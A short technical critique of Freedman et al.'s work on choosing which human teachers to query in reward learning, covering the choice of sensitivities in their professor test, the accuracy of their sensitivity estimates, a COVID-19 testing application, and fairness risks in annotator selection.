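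Choosing which professor to ask is easy in this test, because their sensitivities were 0, 0.01 and 50 and the algorithm knew them. The first professor guesses at random, and the second would be right only 52.5% of the time even if two kinds of paper differed in value by 10. It would take about 40,000 of the second professor's answers to tell a difference of 6 from one of 8. The gain therefore presumably came from asking the third professor, rather than from the useful mistakes that Barnett and colleagues describe. A pool with sensitivities of 0.5, 1 and 2 would test both ideas better.

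Freedman et al. also estimate sensitivities up to scale, using the log-odds of every teacher's choices on one shared pair. They ran 100 simulations with true sensitivities of 0.01 and 1, and scaled the estimates so that the larger was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061. They call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, far larger than the true value of 0.01.

Their second application avoids this difficulty by using outside measures. The "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test for COVID-19, with sensitivities calculated from published medical studies. The task is to find the better of two vaccines. Active selection found the better vaccine with few tests. An algorithm that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward because it saved the cost of testing, but it never learned which vaccine worked better.

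Choosing whom to ask can also strengthen the feedback loop, because an annotator with a low early estimate gets fewer questions and fewer chances to correct it. Freedman et al. warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups of people too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and placing fairness constraints on who receives questions. Sending everyone a small share of randomly chosen questions would also help, since the answers would keep testing each annotator's estimate, however low it is.
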